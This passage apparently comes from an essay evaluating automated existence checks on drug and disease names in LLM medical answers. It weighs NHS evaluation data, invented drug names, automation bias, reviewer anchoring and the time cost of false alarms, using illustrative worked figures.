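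But these patients' records contained only codes from SNOMED CT and dm+d, so every drug the model read about was already on an official list. The prescriptions in the package-insert experiment presumably contained only real drugs too. A public chatbot that reads patients' own descriptions and searches the web encounters planted terms that these systems would not, and models accept many of them. The NHS figures therefore show that an existence check adds little when the input contains only real terms, but they are much weaker evidence about a public chatbot.

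Invented names are also harder to notice than the objection implies. A pharmacist would probably question dimicillin, but a patient has no reason to, and the model usually sounds confident when it uses the name.

The objection is more convincing for inventions that resemble real names, because the software is more likely to match them to something. Suppose that 60 of 100 invented names look nothing like a real one and 40 are close to one, and that the check catches 95% of the first kind and 60% of the second:

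| | Unlike any real name | Close to a real name | Share that are close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| After the check | 3 | 16 | 84% |

The check reduces the number of plausible inventions from 40 to 16, so readers are better off if nothing else changes. The objection is right that most of the remaining inventions are plausible.

The check may make readers less careful. Artsi and colleagues warn that good experiences with a system can lead to blind trust and then to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. When invented names are a small share of the errors, a small loss of vigilance can cancel the whole benefit of the check. Suppose that answers contain 100 errors, ten of them invented names, and readers overlook half of all errors, so 50 get through. If a check removes nine of the invented names, 91 errors remain. If readers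 now overlook 55% of those because the answers look more reliable, about 50 still get through.

### Whether the check frees reviewers for harder errors

An existence check can give human reviewers more time for other errors by removing the simple ones, provided it doesn't raise too many false alarms. Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 answers with 20 medical terms each, and 50 of the 20,000 terms are invented. The check catches 45 of them. A reviewer would take five minutes to establish that each one doesn't exist, so the check saves 225 minutes. Dismissing a false alarm takes one minute, so the check saves time overall only if it raises fewer than 225 false alarms.

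| Share of real terms wrongly flagged | Time saved on invented terms | Time spent on false alarms | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 225 minutes | About 100 minutes | Saves about 2 hours |
| 5% | 225 minutes | About 998 minutes | Costs about 13 hours |

The check saves time only if it wrongly flags less than about 1.1% of the real terms. The calculation leaves out the time saved by successful matches. A reviewer who has never heard of Curry-Jones syndrome can see that it is a listed disease without searching for it. Since unfamiliar real terms may be far more common than invented ones, matches could save more time than flags do.

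Extra time doesn't guarantee that reviewers will find the harder errors. In the NHS evaluation, the clinician saw the model's conclusions before judging each case. The researchers ran the model ten times on each patient to measure its consistency, and from this estimated that it could agree with a clinician on whether a patient had a problem in at most 87.8% of cases. The clinician agreed with it in 95.7%. They attribute the difference to anchoring, in which an initial answer influences a later judgement. A reviewer who starts from a draft with every drug name marked as valid might be influenced in the same way.

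A reviewer who sees "Verified" could think that someone has checked the dose, the interactions and the patient's record as well as the drug names. Developers can reduce this risk by stating what the software checked, for example "All three drug names appear in RxNorm."
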